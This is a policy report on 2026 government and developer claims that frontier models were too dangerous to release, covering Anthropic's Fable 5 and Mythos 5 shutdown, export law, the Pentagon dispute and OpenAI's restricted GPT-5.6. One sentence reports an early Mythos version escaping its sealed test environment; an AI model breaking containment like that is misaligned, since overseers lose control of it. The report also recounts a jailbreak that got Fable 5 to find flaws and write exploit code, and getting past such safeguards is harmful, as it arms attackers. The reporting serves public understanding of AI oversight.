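# Government claims that frontier AI models are too dangerous to release, and whose interests they serve

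## What it means to call a model too dangerous to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. From April 2026 developers held some of these models back from general release, and from June the US government also intervened, on the grounds that criminals or hostile states could use them to break into computer systems or do other serious harm.

The sharpest dispute concerns Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after their release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from both models, according to Forrest (2026) in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*. Anthropic had no easy way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the administration's request,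 according to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*.

Some commentators see these claims as salesmanship. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" by calling a model dangerous, adding some guardrails and selling it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that export controls and restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thinks the developers are "genuinely worried", as quoted in Ostrovsky's TIME article *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026). An order that takes a company's newest products off the market also seems to work against that company's interests.

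People on both sides tend to confuse the question of whether the models were as dangerous as claimed with the question of who gained from the claim. Most evidence about one does not help answer the other.

### Forms of release

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. How fully a developer can undo a release depends mostly on where the file is stored. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from a model kept entirely within one organisation to one whose components are all open to everyone. Four forms of access are enough to describe the disputes of 2026.

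| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Change it or shut it down at will |
| Trusted access | Users whom the developer, the government or both have approved | Watch how they use it and cut them off |
| Public service | More or less anyone with an account | Watch, block requests, close accounts, switch the model off |
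| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Stop offering the download; existing copies stay out |

With both trusted access and a public service, the developer normally keeps the model file. Users send requests to a server that runs the model, and they receive only its answers. The developer can therefore log what people ask and add safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them.) With open weights, the developer loses most of this control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, that the developer does not see what they do with it, and that they can share copies after the official download has closed.

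Limits on access to a model do not always hold. When Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, it planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. At least one group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a vendor, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Leaked weights are harder to contain than unauthorized access, because a developer can shut out an intruder but nobody can recall copied files.

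Even when a developer can withdraw a released model, doing so stops only future use. An attacker who had used the model to find a hole in a bank's software would still know about the hole after the model was switched off. A model may also be in use before its release. Anthropic's staff had been working with an early version of Mythos for six weeks before the public officially heard of it, and in one test an early version escaped the sealed environment meant to contain it.

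### Who is making the claim

A danger claim is a statement that releasing a particular model would create an unacceptable risk of serious harm. It matters a great deal who makes the claim and whose model it is about.

A developer that calls its own model too dangerous to release knows more about that model than anyone else. It has run the tests, and it chooses which results to publish. It gives up sales by holding the model back and may win attention by saying why. It can also change its mind. Just Security noted that the US government still largely left release decisions to the companies in spring 2026.

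A government that calls a model too dangerous to release is usually talking about someone else's product. It can back its claim with an order, does not bear the commercial loss, and may keep its evidence secret. It can also have its own motives. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, so a suspicious reader could see the June order as a continuation of that dispute, while another could see it as a response to something alarming the government had learned.

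The two kinds of claim can also conflict. In April Anthropic said, without any government order, that its model should not go on general release. In June Anthropic had judged Fable 5 fit for the public with its safeguards, but the administration disagreed because it believed users could disable them. The theory that companies exaggerate danger to sell their models fits the first episode much more easily than the second.

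### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained only to predict the next word of a text, which was enough for it to continue a prompt with a page of passable prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a version about a twelfth of the size because it worried about fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The announcement was milder than the phrase later used to describe it, "too dangerous to release". OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that some other researchers could build the same thing.

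OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with progressively larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for misuse between releases. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how the company monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but little technical skill among the people involved and no working tools. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion.

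Meanwhile, a group of students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also made a copy and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was by then no longer a workable strategy, because a motivated group could replicate the results.

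When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This evidence was limited, because monitoring forums such as Reddit can catch amateurs but not state agencies, which don't plan their operations there. OpenAI itself conceded that it could not see every threat. Its research partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that GPT-2 could be tuned to write extremist propaganda. The model therefore had a modest potential for misuse, but as far as anyone could see, hardly anybody misused it.

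According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, rather than withholding models. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT as services, and Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models. But Solaiman, surveying releases up to 2022, found that from GPT-2 on, the more powerful language models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. The public could often use these models, but the companies kept the weights private.

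On 7 April 2026, Anthropic broke with the custom of releasing models with safeguards. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) but said it had no plans to make the model generally available, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete working attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute, which also tested the model, called it a "step up" on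 earlier ones.

Through Project Glasswing, the other half of the decision, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. In June it added about 150 organisations.

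Anthropic thought that releasing the model to everybody that spring would be too dangerous because it could be used to break into computers. This claim was narrower than many retellings of it. In its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, the company stated that its own safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. It still judged catastrophic risks to be low overall, and thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

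OpenAI restricted two models in the same month, on somewhat different grounds. On 14 April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It had trained this version of a model already on general sale to refuse fewer requests for help with security work. OpenAI maintained in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its ordinary models. Two days later it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research. The first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Ostrovsky found it unclear why OpenAI had restricted that model in particular. By September it was available to eligible organisations worldwide, which still had to apply, and a price list was to follow.

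### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Calling a model "dangerous" is too vague to test on its own, since kitchen knives are dangerous too. Researchers who study misuse therefore ask what a release would change. They use three terms, which the example of a burglary will illustrate.

Suppose a shop wants to start selling an electric lock pick in a town where burglars already own crowbars. A burglar can get through six front doors in ten with a crowbar. This is the baseline, or what people can already do with the tools they have. The same burglar can get through nine in ten with the pick, so the uplift is three doors in ten. The marginal risk is the risk of further burglaries because this shop sells the pick. It cannot be worked out from the uplift alone, because it also depends on how many burglars would buy the pick, whether householders fit better locks and, most of all, whether the shop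 across the road already sells the same pick. If it does, the marginal risk from a second seller is close to zero, even though the pick still opens nine doors in ten.

Many critics of the June order argue that similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, said in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a WIRED article from that month, that smaller and cheaper models can match Mythos and Fable with more sophisticated prompting. In April, Anthropic had argued that the capability was not yet available elsewhere, though Logan Graham, its head of testing for such dangers, expected it to be widespread in "6, 12, 24 months". The two positions are less opposed than they look, because withholding a model can be worth a lot at first and much less a year later, when other models have caught up.

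Kapoor and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and defences, and only then looks for evidence that the release adds to that risk. The analyst then considers what new defences people could build and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of open models against these steps and found six of them incomplete. A typical gap was showing that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens without accounting for the same information being available on the internet.

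When they assessed cyber risk in early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. This judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview implies that the second assumption was about to fail, and Glasswing is an attempt to keep the first one true. The researchers also acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh the benefits of a release or what would be lost without one. Even a well-measured marginal risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

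### A true claim can still be a convenient one

A claim that a model is dangerous can be true or false, and either way it may or may not benefit the industry. The motive behind the claim therefore doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a real danger that was also good for business. Simon Willison, a developer and commentator quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous is "a great way to build buzz" but expected that the caution was warranted here. The vulnerability in OpenBSD was real whether or not Anthropic benefited from the publicity, and OpenBSD's maintainers patched it.

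OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 helped make the company famous, but the flood of machine-made disinformation it feared did not visibly arrive in 2019. Leahy, who had no product to promote, held back a copy of much the same model, and that caution was no better founded. This suggests that OpenAI's interest was not what made its fear mistaken, since whether either fear was correct depended on the same facts about the model.

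The remaining case is a real danger that brings the industry little or nothing. Kapoor and colleagues found one in image generators with open weights, which people have used to make sexual pictures of real individuals without their consent. They judged the marginal risk considerable and the harm already demonstrated. The makers of those generators can't use that finding to promote their products. Companies with closed image models may benefit a little from it, but that doesn't make the harm less real.

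Benefit doesn't prove motive either, since a company can profit from a warning it gave in good faith. Wildeford may well be right that the developers are sincerely worried, but sincere people often overestimate dangers. Motive is worth considering when there is little other evidence. For Mythos Preview, outsiders can examine patched flaws and a government institute's tests. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's spokesperson told Ostrovsky only that trusted access lets the company offer capable systems sooner while "managing risk thoughtfully", so a reader who wants to know how large that risk is has to decide how far to trust OpenAI.

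## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The government has not published the evidence that led to its June order, but much of the other paperwork is public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters reached the press, Anthropic published two long statements, and members of Congress put their questions in writing.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that redirected many requests about computer security and biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the Fable launch several times and heard no objection.

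That week, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5's safeguards and found a way to prompt the model into identifying software flaws. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat it could pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber skills of every frontier model, including those from other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

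Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Washington time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Decoder reported that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order. That order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm, so the company missed the deadline in either account. In all the accounts, the government issued the order about a day after hearing Jassy's warning.

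### How an export law reached a chatbot

Lutnick's order was a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identify the provisions he cited.

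1. The act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up in military intelligence work for certain countries, including Russia and China.
2. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by writing to it. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and in private, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.
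3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is a "deemed export". If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled blueprints in San Francisco, the law treats her employer as if it had sent them to France. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt.
4. Lutnick applied these rules to both models. From then on Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and that included its own foreign staff.

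Anthropic had even more trouble telling which users were foreign when they reached the models through business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many of these customers build the model into their own software, which passes on requests from employees Anthropic never deals with directly. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a single request from a foreign employee of an American bank could have been a violation. The only safe way for Anthropic to comply that night was to switch both models off for everyone.

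The government had used such letters before, mostly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. The rule fits a foreign employee who handles the model's weights, because that employee has received the technology itself, but an ordinary user receives only answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not amount to its release, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable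 form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But distillation is also a laborious way to extract technology, so the exclusion of object code counts against that reply.

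*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested another route for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. On that theory, the department could restrict dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign access, it would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein added that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

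Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay later called it "novel and uncertain". The essay's assessment deserves more weight because the letter showed that Lutnick had supported a ban on every foreigner, including British and Canadian users, with a regulation about military intelligence in only a short list of countries. On 23 June a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

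### The missing reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and wrote that Anthropic would need one "until further notice". He gave no basis for the requirement, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story. He didn't identify the military intelligence use he feared or tell Anthropic what it would have to fix.

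The public explanation came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or remove the model. "Dario refused," he added, in a post which the Miami Herald quoted. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon.

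Anthropic disputed nearly all of this the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

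Anthropic also argued that every model on the market can be jailbroken in some narrow way, so a government that recalled models for narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good argument against a general rule, but it doesn't fully answer the administration's position. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. If so, a hole in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same hole in another model's, because Fable 5's safeguards restrict more dangerous abilities. The question is then whether Amazon's method reached the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic maintained that it did not, and later reported that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report.

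Anthropic's first account of the evidence was milder than its second. On 12 June it described a technique for identifying flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Writing exploit code is a step closer to an attack than identifying a flaw, but Anthropic classed the whole episode as routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask.

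Anthropic complained on 12 June that the order had followed no transparent process set out in law. It did not object to the government having the power to block dangerous models. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to do so after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing reasons on 18 June. They sent him twelve questions and requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Several questions were about law, such as whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. On the danger itself, the members asked for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether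 the department had tested all the models against the same standard. Another question was whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily and, if so, when and on what evidence. An outsider would need roughly these answers to judge the order, and Lutnick's letter of 12 June answers none of the questions about evidence.

### Partial access and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts that week, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

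Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June, in a second letter. Citing "significant progress", he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). For a few days, the model with fewer safeguards was therefore back in use while the one with more was still offline. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people close to the talks who said that Amodei had reduced friction by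 staying in the background and that his co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick.

On Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Neither side has published a signed agreement, so the terms have to come from Anthropic's post of 30 June. The company had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks certain requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also made four commitments:

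- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them
- to set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research with the government
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

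Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The commitments are looser than a licence, and none gives the government a formal veto. But Lutnick had written in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and after the withdrawal the company was still coordinating with officials over which Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

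Anthropic wrote in the post that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view correctly, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that its head had treated as inadequate.

### The fight with the Pentagon

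When the order came, Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth announced on social media that he was naming the company a supply chain risk, and accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric", as the Gulf Times reported. He made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic became the first American company to receive it.

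The department's reasons appear in the later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. Officials cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to alter the model. They also said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This episode made them doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and denied having any remote "kill switch".

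Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It has won one and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation under the narrower law on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing a critic, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

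The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April three judges declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with the military during an active conflict, in an order quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but read the act as covering any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever the supplier's motives.

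Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, since it lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", and that it should not apply to a contractor who openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The two courts also disagree about motive. Lin saw retaliation for criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026),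 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remained in force in the meantime.

Neither ruling bears on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The Pentagon's complaint was also the opposite of Lutnick's. Hegseth objected that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, while the June order followed a report that its restrictions were too easy to get past.

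### Why the government acted

Some evidence suggests that the security worry was sincere, and the best of it dates from before Amazon's call. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic over the spread of Mythos. The administration had approved access for 111 outside organisations, and the company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off quickly when asked. People linked to China were also reportedly suspected of having used Mythos, but Fortune (2026) noted that nobody had shown evidence of this, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with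 the company.

This worry explains the order's terms better than the jailbreak does. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a ban on foreigners is an odd response to it. And a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from partners who were supposed to have it without those safeguards. Both decisions make sense if officials were mainly concerned about who had access to the underlying model. The June 26 letter fits too, because Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations that the government had approved. This is an inference, and officials may simply have used export law, which works by restricting foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available.

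The evidence of haste is harder to dispute. The government acted on a third party's report within a day, gave the company no written evidence and chose a regulation that fitted the case badly. Its order also locked out some of the engineers who would have to repair the safeguards. Officials reportedly began by demanding safeguards that could not be bypassed, then settled two and a half weeks later for a filter aimed at one technique. They could have been sincerely worried and still acted hastily, and those who were worried were probably readier to accept the most alarming reading of Amazon's report.

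The third explanation is hostility between the administration and Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The Decoder, drawing on a source who spoke to Axios, reported that the White House wanted to send a message. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Officials seem to have been responding to Anthropic's defiance as well as to the danger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

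But if the aim was leverage in the Pentagon dispute, the government gained very little. Nothing in Anthropic's published commitments concerns autonomous weapons or surveillance, and Commerce lifted its controls while the lawsuits continued. Lin's finding of retaliation concerns a different department's decision three months earlier. No public document shows that a grudge caused the order, though one may well have made officials less patient.

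The administration had no such feud with OpenAI, yet within two weeks it pressed the company to limit GPT-5.6. This counts against the idea that only Anthropic's politics attracted attention. But OpenAI agreed to the request, and Anthropic had refused one, so the comparison can't show whether the government would have issued the same order against a company it liked.

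## Government review of new models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's much stricter order against Anthropic. It invited AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. By the end of June, officials were vetting a list of OpenAI's customers. By August, they had written rules for the whole procedure but declined to publish them.

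### Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department was already testing some models by agreement. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that, even before there was an order, the leading companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

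Trump was due to sign a first version of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared that draft with the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order gives it 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, Lutnick, to the list of people to consult. The draft had skipped him and named the head of one of his department's agencies. Within a month of being added, Lutnick was questioning OpenAI's chief executive about an unreleased model. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, found the two versions otherwise practically the same. He thought Sacks had won a battle over the delay but "lost the war".

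Section 3 of the order, published in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

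A reasonable argument for keeping such a test secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether a model crossed it, or whether the NSA treats two companies' models alike. The test also measures only hacking ability, so it would miss a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers.

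Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and choose "trusted partners" together with officials. The order provides for up to 30 days of government access before the model is released to those partners, although press accounts usually describe it as up to 30 days before the later public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September, the partners might get it on 1 October, but the order sets no date for public release. The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore limits only the wait before the partners get the model.

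The partners are supposed to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which is also the purpose of Project Glasswing. Another section of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The administration evidently saw these models as defensive tools as well as threats. Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself. Under the order, the government and the developer choose partners together, but it sets no rule for what happens if they disagree.

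Supporters of the order most often quote the last clause of section 3, under which nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause is narrower than it sounds, because section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. When Lutnick demanded a licence from Anthropic on 12 June, he relied on the export control act, so he didn't formally breach the clause, and Anthropic couldn't have sued him for breaching it. Just Security pointed out that the administration gave up little by including the clause, since it could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute, and the order cites none.

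### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the American public lost its main official source of information about new models, CAISI's public reports on model tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause these reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

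According to the Journal, the decision came amid growing worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Competition for authority within the government may also have played a part. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross. OpenAI, one of the companies under review, had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.

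Because of the pause, the public learned of CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which had a clear interest in sharing it. A published summary would have been the government's easiest way to answer people who doubted the June order. But the lack of one doesn't show that the tests found nothing alarming, because officials imposed the pause three days before the dispute began.

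### Roughly twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. On 24 June, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported the next day that two White House offices, Cairncross's and the science office, had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

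OpenAI complied but objected to the process. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which the company published on 26 June, said the process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It called the preview a short-term step towards broad release. Altman posted on X that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch.

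OpenAI executives said in a WIRED story, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that the company sought approval for customers by sending the government a list and getting feedback on it, but they couldn't share details of how the White House decided. They also said the voluntary framework did not exist yet. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story carried by WCCB Charlotte, put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight."

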